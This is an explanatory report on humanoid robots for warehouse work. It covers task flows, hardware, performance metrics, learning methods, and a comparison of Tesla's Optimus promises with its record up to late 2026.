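# Humanoid robots and warehouse work: what Tesla's Optimus and its rivals have promised and shown

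## Warehouse work and the robots meant to do it

A humanoid robot is a machine with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, designed to work in spaces and with tools made for people. Makers include the US-based companies Tesla, Agility (Agility Robotics until March 2026), Figure, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, and Chinese companies such as AgiBot and Unitree. Several of these companies see warehouses as an early market because much warehouse work consists of lifting an object in one place and setting it down in another. This work is harder than it looks, because people do it quickly and with little apparent thought.

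### One order through the building

Suppose a customer orders a boxed kettle and a pair of socks in a thin plastic bag. Both items reached the warehouse by truck some weeks earlier. According to the textbook chapter *Warehouse Functions and Flows*, they pass through receiving, put-away, storage, picking and shipping. Firms use different names for these stages, but the tasks hardly vary.

Unloading is heavy work. The cartons vary in size and weight and may sit anywhere from the floor to above head height. The worker also has to count them, compare the count with the supplier's packing list and notice damage such as a crushed corner. Judgement matters because unloading is the warehouse's only chance to catch a shortage or damage and claim for it.

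Putting the goods away takes more walking and less thought. The warehouse management system, the software that records where everything is, assigns a shelf location. The worker goes there, places the carton and scans a barcode to confirm. Some warehouses put any product in any free slot, which saves space, but similar-looking products can end up side by side.

According to the software vendor NetSuite, picking accounts for more than half of a typical warehouse's operating costs, and travel between shelves takes the most time. To pick a bag of socks, a worker walks to the right bin, finds the socks, takes only one bag, and drops it into a tote, a reusable plastic bin for moving goods through the building. A kettle is easy to grip, but a bag of socks is limp and slippery and changes shape when touched, so the worker's fingers and eyes have to work together.

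At the packing bench, a worker checks the contents, chooses a box, adds padding, closes the box and sticks on a label. The worker needs both hands to handle material that bends, and this is the last point at which anyone can catch a wrong item cheaply. Next, a person or machine sorts the parcels, turning each one so that a scanner can read the label and sending it towards the right carrier. Sorting takes almost no walking, but the pace must be steady because the belt keeps moving. Palletising means stacking boxes on a wooden platform, with heavy ones low and no gaps that would let the load shift on the journey. Loading the truck then repeats the lifting and carrying of the first step in reverse.

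Empty totes have to go back to where the pickers need them. IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting to Work* reported in January 2024 that people do much of this work even in highly automated warehouses. Agility chose tote moving as the first job for its robot, Digit. The choice makes sense because totes have a standard size and are hard to damage, and moving them takes little judgement. Moving totes is also much easier than picking items such as socks, so success at it is weak evidence that a robot can handle the other steps in filling an order.

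### The parts of a humanoid

Each powered joint contains an electric motor and, usually, a gearbox. The motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the gears trade speed for force. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.3-metre humanoid whose knee motor turns sixteen times for each turn of the joint. Such low gearing loses little to friction, so the controller can estimate from the motor's current alone how hard a joint is pushing. The robot's learned control program sets new targets 50 times a second, and the joint controllers make corrections 1,000 times a second. A two-legged robot needs this constant correction just to stay upright.

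Hands are harder to build than legs. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes several hand designs, including linkage hands and tendon hands. In a linkage hand, typically, six small motors push stiff rods, and each rod bends more than one joint. These hands are strong, cheap (one sells for about $930) and good for simple gripping, but poor at moving an object within the palm. In a tendon hand, motors in the forearm pull cords that run to the fingers. This allows a light hand with twenty or more independently driven joints, but the cords rub, stretch and go slack. According to patent analyses, Tesla's latest Optimus hand uses the tendon design.

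Many working robots have no fingers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in September 2025 that industry still relied on suction cups or two flat jaws that open and close, and that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but Pei's figures on wear give his claim some support. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. At that rate, a hand would reach its rated limit in one to two months. Pei warns against treating that as a replacement date, because test loads may differ from warehouse loads.

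Cameras in the head give the robot its main view of the work, and some makers add more elsewhere. Figure put a camera in each palm of its Figure 03 robot, introduced in October 2025, for when a shelf or the robot's own arm blocks the main view. The company says the robot's fingertip sensors respond to a force of three grams, which would help the robot tell a firm grip from the start of a slip.

The battery, usually in the torso, limits how long a humanoid can work at a stretch. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists a battery life of four hours for the production version of its Atlas robot, or two hours with heavy lifting. Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes, and a flat battery recharges in an hour and a half. On those figures, one spare battery per robot would allow nearly continuous work.

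An onboard computer turns camera images and joint readings into movement commands, commonly using neural networks trained on examples of people doing the task. A wireless link connects it to the customer's systems. *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026) reports, for instance, that Agility's fleet software exchanges information with the warehouse management system. Without that link, a robot could carry totes well but carry the wrong ones.

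### Legs, wheels or a fixed arm

The argument for a human shape is that aisles, stairs, shelf heights and handles suit a human body, so a machine with the same body should be able to use them unaltered. Brooks calls this the hope of making robots "plug compatible" with people, and quotes the chief executive of Figure, who sees a choice between millions of kinds of specialised robot and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, is more careful and expects an advantage only to the extent that a place is laid out for the human body.

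A robot with a humanlike torso can ride on wheels, so legs need a separate justification. Agility Robotics' *Why Humanoid Robots Need Legs* argues that legs can handle stairs, kerbs and cable covers, and that they let a robot reach high while keeping a small footprint. The company concedes that wheels are better for carrying heavy loads across long flat floors, which many warehouses have. Emily Vetterick, an engineering director at Amazon, told IEEE Spectrum that she was interested in using Digit in Amazon's older buildings, which have narrow aisles, roof supports and floor mats. Amazon's newer warehouses have flat floors and wide aisles that suit wheels.

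A robot's legs don't have to copy human ones either. Digit's knees bend backwards, and Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said at a conference that this is because forward-bending knees get in the way of picking things up (Goldman, 2024, *Agility Robotics’ humanoid Digit robot is working hard*).

Legs also have drawbacks. A two-legged robot typically has six powered joints in each leg, whereas a wheeled robot can manage with two powered joints in all, as Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) observe in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle*. Every extra joint adds weight, expense and another part that can break. Ning and colleagues, some of whom work for AgiBot, measured the difference in power use on a robot that can either walk or roll. At 0.4 metres a second it drew 133 watts walking and 94 rolling, and at one metre a second it drew 173 and 111. The robot was small and the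 laboratory floor was flat, so the exact ratio may not carry over to a full-size robot. The extra 62 watts at the higher speed would add little to an electricity bill, and matters mainly because it shortens the time between charges. The robot was steadier on feet than on wheels when standing still under a heavy load, but when it moved, its arms shook less on wheels.

A robot may not need to balance or travel if the goods come to it. An arm bolted beside a conveyor can sort parcels or stack a pallet all day. Vetterick said that Amazon would not want a robot where a conveyor already does the job. So a humanoid often has to be better than both a person and a machine designed for a single kind of job. Brooks expects the makers to move gradually towards such machines anyway, fitting wheels and simple grippers but still calling their robots "humanoid".

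### Measuring the work

*Cycle time* is the time a worker or robot takes to complete one repetition of a task. A short video can show it, but alone it is a poor guide to performance over a whole shift. *Throughput* is the number of items handled per hour, after accounting for stops and errors. The *error rate* is the share of items that the robot drops, damages or puts in the wrong place. An *intervention* is any occasion when a person must reset, correct, help or steer the robot. *Availability* is the share of scheduled hours in which the robot is working or able to work, so a robot left idle because no totes have arrived still counts as available.

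Suppose a robot and a worker each move totes from a shelf to a conveyor for one hour. The robot moves each tote faster, but it stops six times and stands idle for three minutes each time until someone restarts it. It loses 18 minutes in total, so it could move fewer totes than the worker over the hour.

| One invented hour | Robot | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 30 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Charging or rest | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
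| Stopped, awaiting or receiving help | 18 minutes | none |
| Time spent moving totes | 36 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Totes moved | 72 | 90 |
| Dropped or misplaced | 3 | 1 |
| Throughput | 69 an hour | 89 an hour |

The robot's cycle time implies 120 totes an hour, but the warehouse gets 69. The robot's availability is 60%, or 67% if the operator leaves charging time out of the schedule, which is one reason to ask how a company calculated its availability figure. Reducing stops would help more than speeding up the arms. Halving the interventions would raise the totes moved per hour from 72 to 90, while cutting the cycle to 25 seconds would raise them to 86.

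Each stop also takes up a helper's time. If the helper needs two minutes per stop, one person can look after at most five of these robots, and in practice fewer, because some will stop at the same time.

### Teleoperation and robots-as-a-service

*Teleoperation* is control of a robot by a person, often at a distance, through a headset, gloves or other controls. Usually the operator moves one device and the robot reproduces the motion, which the standards body ISO (2025) calls leader-follower control in its draft robotics vocabulary. A headset tracks the operator's hands with cameras and is cheap and quick to set up, but it cannot track fingers that pass out of sight and gives no feeling of contact. Pei cites a user study in which operators using a camera-based system never succeeded at wiping a whiteboard or typing. Gloves track the fingers more reliably. Frames worn on the arm or hand can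 push back when the robot touches something, but each frame fits only one design of robot hand.

Companies use teleoperation to record training examples, and it can also get a robot out of trouble on the job. Boston Dynamics lists it as one of three operating modes for Atlas, along with autonomous work and control from a tablet. A demonstration under remote control shows what a robot's motors and hands can do, but not whether it can do the job alone. If the robot needs an operator all day, the warehouse still needs a worker for the job, just working remotely.

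*Robots-as-a-service* is a contract under which the customer pays a recurring fee for robots instead of buying them. By July 2024, Agility had such a contract with the logistics company GXO for Digit to put totes onto conveyors at a Spanx facility in Georgia. Goldman reported that Johnson, speaking at the same conference, said the project was already bringing in monthly revenue. Agility also sells the robot outright, according to Demaitre. A fee spares the customer a large purchase of unproven equipment and, depending on the terms, makes the maker pay for breakdowns. It can also hide that cost, because a maker eager for a well-known customer may charge less than it spends on repairs, visiting engineers and remote operators.

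### Five levels of evidence

An *edited video* is the weakest evidence because its maker chooses what to leave out. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a laboratory where a humanoid failed for months to take the cap off a bottle, then finally succeeded in an attempt that became one second of the demonstration film. Cuts are a warning sign. In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti notes that most shots in a Tesla video lasted two or three seconds, and that scientific papers in his field must include uncut footage.

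A *live demonstration* is unedited but can still be rehearsed, and the maker picks the objects, the lighting and the floor. An operator may also be steering the robot out of view. Speaking to Science Friday, the journalist James Vincent repeated a phrase from Nvidia's director of robotics, "blind gymnast", for a robot that performs a perfect backflip but cannot adapt to anything around it. A few minutes on a stage cannot show that a robot can do what a warehouse needs, which is to repeat the same dull action thousands of times in varying conditions.

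In a *pilot at a customer's site*, the robot handles real goods and someone other than its maker observes. How much the pilot shows depends largely on how closely it resembles the intended job. When Amazon began testing Digit in late 2023, it used a flat, empty floor at its own research site, and Vetterick called it a very small initial test that did not reflect Amazon's intended use. The test was closer to a demonstration than to a pilot in a working warehouse.

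In a *paid deployment*, the customer thinks the robot is worth paying for, and the robot has to work within ordinary shifts. Even so, the published figures often come from the maker alone, so Pei distinguishes where a result was obtained from who reported it.

A *repeat order* is the strongest of the five, because the customer has seen its own records of throughput and interventions, including those it never published, and has decided to buy more. It can be weaker evidence when the customer is also an investor, as the parts maker Schaeffler is in Agility, and may have reasons to order beyond the robot's performance. It can also be weaker when the order is conditional. The more than $300 million of orders that Agility reported in June 2026 for its next Digit depend on contractual milestones, so they show what customers will buy if the new robot performs, rather than a decision to buy again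 because the old one did.

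## How a humanoid learns a handling task and why it fails

A conventional factory arm repeats a path that an engineer programmed. That works as long as every part arrives in the same position, but a bag of socks can lie in a bin in many different ways. Makers of humanoids therefore train neural networks on examples of the work, hoping that the networks will also work in situations that differ from the examples.

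### From an instruction to a joint movement

When an operator tells a humanoid to put socks in a tote, the robot usually relies mainly on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers often build it on a model that has already learned from web data to connect pictures with words. The robot can then recognize a sock without further training, but developers still have to teach it how to pick one up.

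Large networks interpret scenes well but run slowly, and a robot must correct its grip on a slipping object within a fraction of a second. Many designs therefore use two networks. In *Helix*, the first version of Figure's control system, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a summary, as a list of numbers, to a fast network that issues joint commands 200 times a second. According to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the slow network has about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and runs seven to nine times a second, while the fast one has 80 million. The robot therefore makes more than twenty small adjustments for each update from the slow network. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, in which one model plans the steps and tracks progress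 and another moves the robot.

A robot on legs also has to stay upright while it works. Lifting something shifts its balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* explains. Older robots avoided the problem by walking, stopping, steadying themselves and then grasping. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network underneath the other two, which handles balance and whole-body movement. According to Aigazine's *Figure unveils Helix 02*, this network has about ten million parameters and sends commands 1,000 times a second. It replaced some 109,000 lines of handwritten code.

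Figure trained this balance network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score well. A real robot would break long before it had practised enough, so Figure used more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Its engineers varied the simulated conditions at random so that real conditions would fall within the range used in training. Simulation suits balance better than handling, because engineers can model a rigid body on two feet fairly accurately, but a thin plastic bag crumples in ways that are hard to reproduce. For handling, developers rely mostly on recordings of people.

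### Recordings of people

During teleoperation, the robot's own cameras and joint sensors record the inputs the network will later receive and the outputs it should produce. Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will become dexterous, quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the usual routine, in which an operator repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times and a network learns to mimic it. Holson says these recordings contain no force feedback at the wrist, no touch, and little control of the fingers beyond opening and closing. He estimates from videos that the precision is one to three centimetres.

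Pretraining reduces the number of examples that each new task requires. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, which makes control models for other firms' robots, describes training a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots before training it on the target task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. A pretrained model with some extra training matched or beat models trained on a single task on nearly every task. Parada reports that Google DeepMind can adapt its on-device model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

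Copying an operator has two weaknesses, even when the operator performs well. First, the robot can be only about as good as the demonstrations. Speed is a partial exception, because Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes a way to run the learned movements faster than people demonstrated them. Second, small errors compound. If the hand drifts two centimetres from any position in the demonstrations, the network has no example to follow from there, so the hand is likely to drift further.

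Teleoperation data is also slow to collect, because each hour of it takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. Several companies, including Tesla with Optimus, have therefore turned to video of people doing ordinary work. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of video from wearable cameras. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which the public had uploaded over 16 million videos. Figure had paid the contributors $15 million, or less than a dollar a video, and planned to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year.

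Robots cannot simply copy what they see in human video because people look and move differently from robots, a problem Physical Intelligence calls a domain gap. Adding more data may not help much either unless the data is varied. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* cites research by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, who used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot attempts. Performance kept improving as they added new places and objects, but more demonstrations in the same setting eventually contributed little. A warehouse operator who wants a robot to handle new stock would therefore do better to film fifty products a few times each than one product a thousand times.

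### Practice and correction

Amin and colleagues addressed the limits of copying by having the robot practise. The robot attempted the task, and a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert watched and took over by remote control when something went wrong. The team then trained a second network to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remained until success.

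Suppose that estimate is 400 steps as the robot reaches for a shirt, and 320 steps after it has moved for 50. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, which gives that movement an *advantage* of 30. If it had instead dropped the shirt and the estimate had risen to 600, the advantage would be 400 − 50 − 600, or −250. The team labels a movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. An expert's corrections always count as positive. The main model trains on both good and bad movements, along with their labels. When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive label, which steers it towards better movements.

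The tests covered laundry folding, espresso making and cardboard-box assembly. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds for a T-shirt or a double espresso, 500 for a button-up shirt and 600 for a box. On the button-up shirts and the espresso, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. According to a summary page, *Pi Series (Physical Intelligence)*, the resulting success rate was above 90%. In separate runs the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The robot was a pair of arms on a fixed mount with simple two-jaw grippers, not a humanoid, and did not have to balance.

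Customers of Physical Intelligence follow a similar routine. They record people doing the task, train a model on the recordings, test it, and record more examples of whatever went wrong. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes mundane failures: a garment was inside out, an ingredient would not stay in a scoop, a part landed in the wrong position. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot ran without help 92% of the time, and that a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The packing rate is more relevant to warehouse work, but it doesn't show how much help the robot needed. A partner company quoted by Physical Intelligence credits the newer model with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so people were still helping that company's robots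 remotely.

### Unfamiliar objects and places

Warehouses keep receiving new products, so a robot that can handle only the objects it trained on will need constant retraining. Rivière and Denain call this limitation the main bottleneck. They found that developers rarely demonstrate success with new objects or in new places, and they advise readers not to assume a robot can handle either unless a test shows it.

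Where tests exist, the results depend heavily on the test. According to rayansmalik's *Startups to Join*, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, from April 2025, succeeded at about 80% of tasks in homes it had not seen. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that the same model scores 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark. The tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither predicts how well the model would handle a shelf of mixed stock.

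A year later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported the first signs that a model could recombine skills to do something that wasn't in its training data, such as using an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. One researcher said in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that half an hour of rewording the instructions raised the rate to 95%. The robot evidently had the skill already, and most of the early failures came from how the instructions were worded.

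Figure published a more careful test, this time on a humanoid, in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robot tidy up toys, make a bed and fold towels, without collecting any data there first. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot got no credit for tidying unless it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that an attempt failed if a person intervened for safety. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, but it checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in that training, so only the homes and the objects were new. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

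Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, describes this as a rise from 9%, which suggests that Figure's robot improved sixfold. The 9% came from a comparison network with the same design and task training but no pretraining on human video. That network was not Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which Figure had built on a ready-made vision-language model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human video helps a humanoid, but little evidence of how much the product improved. A comparison with Helix 02 is less dramatic but still favourable. According to 爱范儿, the new model had the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where Figure had collected data, and it needed half as much task data.

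Figure also found that the model's errors in predicting movements fell smoothly as the team increased the video data eightfold. That makes further gains likely, but it isn't known how many more chores the robot would complete as those errors shrink. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a demonstration described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

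For warehouse work, the success rate for handling a single item would matter more than the rate for completing a whole chore, and the robot's rate per item was probably much higher than 56%. If it tidied up 14 toys successfully at that overall rate, with an equal and independent chance of success on each, it must have put away each toy correctly about 96% of the time, since 0.96^14 is roughly 0.56.

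### What rare errors do to a shift

A success rate of 96% is good in a laboratory but poor in a warehouse, where a robot handling 1,000 items a shift would fail 40 times on average.

Many of these failures need not involve a person. During Figure's test, the robot missed a toy, changed its angle and tried again without help. If a robot recovers by itself from a share *r* of its failures, people have to handle the remaining *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The table uses an assumed *r* of 90%.

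| Success per handling | Failures in 1,000 handlings | Calls for help, with 90% recovery | Chance of a shift with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 5 | under 1% |
| 98% | 20 | 2 | 14% |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Recovering from failures can reduce calls for help as much as a large gain in accuracy. A robot at 98% accuracy that recovers from nine in ten failures calls for help about as often as one at 99.8% that never recovers. Recovery also saves time. If each call takes three minutes, 20 failures without recovery stop the robot for an hour. If the robot recovers from 18 of them with 20-second retries and calls for help with the other two, it loses 12 minutes.

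The calculation overestimates the robot's reliability in two ways. It treats failures as independent, but a robot that cannot grip one kind of bag will probably fail on the second attempt for the same reason. It also assumes that the robot detects every failure. A dropped kettle is obvious, but a robot that picks up two pairs of socks stuck together may carry on, and no one finds the mistake until the item reaches the packing bench or the customer's home.

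Drawing on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that purpose-built robots that pick items or unload boxes in warehouses succeed over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. They report that a Figure humanoid had a success rate of about 95% in an hour-long parcel-handling demonstration, working at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, which suggests that a humanoid can come much closer to the reliability of purpose-built robots on one narrow, repeated job.

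Proving a high success rate also takes many handlings. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an observer would need to see about 3,000 handlings in a row without a failure. Figure's 420 attempts are plenty to distinguish 9% from 56%, but a test of that size could not distinguish 99% from 99.9% with any confidence, which would take long runs on real stock.

### Brooks's argument about touch

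Brooks argued in September 2025 that humanoids trained on video will not become dexterous, however much video their makers collect. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that in each case engineers had first found a way to put the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed for other purposes. Nobody has done this for touch, and there is no established way to record it, store it or play it back.

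Brooks argued that human hands depend on touch. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Video of her hands would show the movements but not the forces. He criticised Figure's and Tesla's plans to train robots on video, and predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

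The match films support a weaker claim than the one Brooks draws from them. The woman did light the match, though she still had feeling in the rest of her hand. When a reader suggested that slow robots could compensate by working around the clock, Brooks answered that speed was not his point, and that robots would not learn the tasks at all with the current approaches.

Other readers challenged Brooks on the same weakness. One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who holds down an office job. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from what factory work requires, and that nobody without touch can pull the right object out of a bag without looking inside. Pickers do something similar whenever an arm blocks the view into a deep bin. Another reader proposed using other sensors in place of touch. Brooks did not object, because he was criticizing only training that relies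 on ordinary cameras alone. A third noted that language models had learned to use words without contact with the things the words describe, and suggested that enough video might likewise teach robots to use their hands, but doubted that anyone could collect enough.

Other prominent researchers share his doubts about data. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility said it is fundamentally flawed to assume that more training data is the answer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that methods that succeed for language do not work for robotics.

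Physical Intelligence gave the most direct reply to Brooks in December 2025, when it attempted tasks he had cited as beyond humanoids. Holson had proposed them as things any eight-year-old can do. Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of about 52%. In one task, a robot put a key in a lock and turned it, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". The robot was five times slower than a person and had probably trained on those particular locks. The company had also trained it on hours of recordings for each task rather than on human video alone. Even so, the robot did something that looks close to impossible if Brooks's argument is right.

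Figure's 56% result shows that human video can help a robot find things, move around furniture and grip soft objects, but it hardly tests fine handling. Before the test, Holson had named towel folding as a task that needs neither much force at the wrist nor any feeling in the fingers, and toys and bedding are similarly easy to handle. Google DeepMind's demonstrations come closer to testing fine handling. Parada describes Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot tying knots and sealing a zip-lock bag with a five-fingered hand of 22 joints, but gives no success rates and says that speed and precision still need work to reach the human level.

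Figure has moved some way towards Brooks's position, since Helix 02 uses fingertip touch sensors as well as cameras. Figure's millions of videos contain no touch data, so the robot will have to learn what the sensor readings mean mainly from its own experience. On the evidence so far, Brooks was too categorical in saying that robots trained without touch would not learn such tasks, but nobody has published a high success rate for fine work on unfamiliar objects. In warehouses, the dispute matters mainly for picking, since moving a tote requires little sense of touch.

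### Fingers, gears and batteries

A well-trained robot still wears out, and the hands usually fail first. A finger has room only for thin cords or rods, small bearings and fine wires, and these carry the full force of the grip thousands of times a day. Parts further up the arm can fail too. According to Sacra's *Figure AI*, the main reliability lessons from the Figure 02 robot's time in a factory concerned the electronics in the forearm and wrist, which Figure redesigned for the next model with simpler cooling.

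Heat is a problem because a motor's turning force rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Doubling the load on a joint therefore produces four times the heat. Holding a box still does no mechanical work, but the motors keep drawing current and warming up. Wrist motors are small and have little metal around them to carry the heat away.

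A high gear ratio lets a small motor lift a heavy load, but a bump to the arm can send a damaging shock through the gear teeth. A low ratio avoids much of that shock but needs a larger, heavier motor. As the teeth wear, looseness, or play, develops between them. One degree of play at the shoulder moves a hand 70 centimetres away by about 12 millimetres, enough to miss the edge of a bag. Stretched cords have the same effect on fingers. The network learned its commands on a new robot, and a worn one no longer responds to them in quite the same way. Figure's package-handling system partly compensates by using its cameras to recalibrate each robot.

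Walking drains a humanoid's battery faster than it would if the robot moved as people do. Brooks points out that human tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next, whereas most humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to correct every wobble. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) puts running time at two to four hours, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve. A larger battery adds weight that the legs have to carry, which offsets some of the gain. Boston Dynamics' figures for Atlas imply that a robot doing heavy lifting without a spare battery would work only 57% of the time. A quick battery swap avoids most of that downtime, but a worn hand can be replaced as quickly only if the maker designs it to come off easily.

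## Tesla Optimus: the promises and the record

The carmaker Tesla has been developing Optimus, a humanoid robot, since 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects it to bring in most of the company's revenue eventually, and has repeatedly named dates by which large numbers of the robots would be at work. His forecasts combine the claims that Tesla can build the robots in quantity, that they can do useful work, and that they can do warehouse work. By early December 2026, Tesla had begun to provide evidence for the first claim but had shown little for the second, and its public statements contained no measurements relevant to the third.

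### Promises up to 2025

Musk announced the robot in August 2021 at a Tesla event where a dancer in a robot costume stood in for it. He said a prototype would probably be ready the following year, and in September 2022 one walked on stage and waved, with no cable holding it up. Staff wheeled out a second, newer model because it could not yet walk. Musk said Optimus would probably cost less than $20,000 and might reach customers in three to five years, or between 2025 and 2027.

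Tesla began claiming in June 2024 that Optimus was doing actual work. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla's official account described two robots as "performing tasks in the factory autonomously". At that month's shareholder meeting, Musk said he expected between one and two thousand robots to be working in Tesla's factories in 2025. He also hoped for "high production" in 2026 so that other companies could use the robots, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*.

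In October 2024, a group of Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at an evening event near Los Angeles. People were operating them remotely, which many viewers learned only afterwards. The event was therefore evidence only about the robot's hardware. Tesla's later public demonstrations, which included handing out bottles of water, also relied heavily on teleoperation, according to Electrek.

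Musk raised the target again in January 2025, telling investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He expected several thousand of them to be useful by December, and added, "Yes, I'm confident they will do useful things."

### The answer of January 2026

A year later, on 28 January 2026, an investor asked Musk how many robots were performing production tasks in Tesla's factories, what jobs they did and how they had affected output. Musk gave no number, according to the transcript, *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*. He said that Optimus was still in research and development and had done "some basic tasks in the factory", but that "it's not in usage in our factories in a material way". Tesla had the robots there mainly so they could learn.

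Electrek takes this to mean that the number of useful robots was zero and that Tesla's earlier claims were false. Zero is a fair reading for practical purposes. The charge of falsehood goes too far for the June 2024 statement, since two robots could have done a simple task unaided, as a test, without ever contributing much to production. Musk also explained that Tesla retires old versions as it develops new ones, which would leave few in use at any moment. (Still, a factory with a robot that saved labour would have good reason to keep it until a better one arrived.)

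The January 2025 forecast is much harder to defend. Musk was predicting what his own company would build and use within eleven months, and Electrek found no evidence that it built even hundreds of robots.

| Date | What Tesla or Musk said | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype would probably be ready in 2022 | One walked on stage in September 2022 |
| September 2022 | Customers might get robots in three to five years, probably for under $20,000 | No outside deliveries, open orders or price |
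| June 2024 | Two robots were working autonomously in a factory | Musk has since said that robots did basic tasks but were not in material use |
| June 2024 | One to two thousand robots would be working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies, "hopefully" in 2026 | Tesla expects its first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| October 2024 | Robots served guests at an event | People were operating them |
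| January 2025 | About 10,000 built that year, with several thousand doing useful things | Missed, with no evidence of even hundreds |
| January 2026 | Tesla would unveil the third version by March | Eight months late, with no date |
| January 2026 | Production would start before the end of 2026 | Started by October |
| January 2026 | Sales would begin by the end of 2027 | Still the plan |
| October 2026 | A video of unscripted tasks would appear in a month or two | Apparently still to come, with the two months ending on 21 December |

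Tesla met its target dates for the first prototype and the start of production, but it has so far missed every deadline for the number of robots at work. Its 2027 dates for factory equipment are therefore more credible than those for useful robots.

### Building the robots

Tesla ended production of its Model S and Model X cars to make room for Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California (Mathews, 2026, *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*). It designed the new line to eventually make a million robots a year. The same factory has capacity for just over 550,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars a year (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Tesla is preparing a second robot line in Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year.

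Tesla announced in its third-quarter report, on 21 October 2026, that production had begun on the Fremont line. It said the line's robots were the first it had built to production quality and that its manufacturing process was now suitable for a commercial product. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the passage. But the report gave no output, orders or revenue for Optimus, and Tesla left the Optimus entry blank in the table of factory capacities, as 易 (2026) noted in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Newness alone doesn't explain the blank, since Tesla also began making the Cybercab, its driverless two-seat car, in 2026 and listed a capacity of more than 125,000 a year for it.

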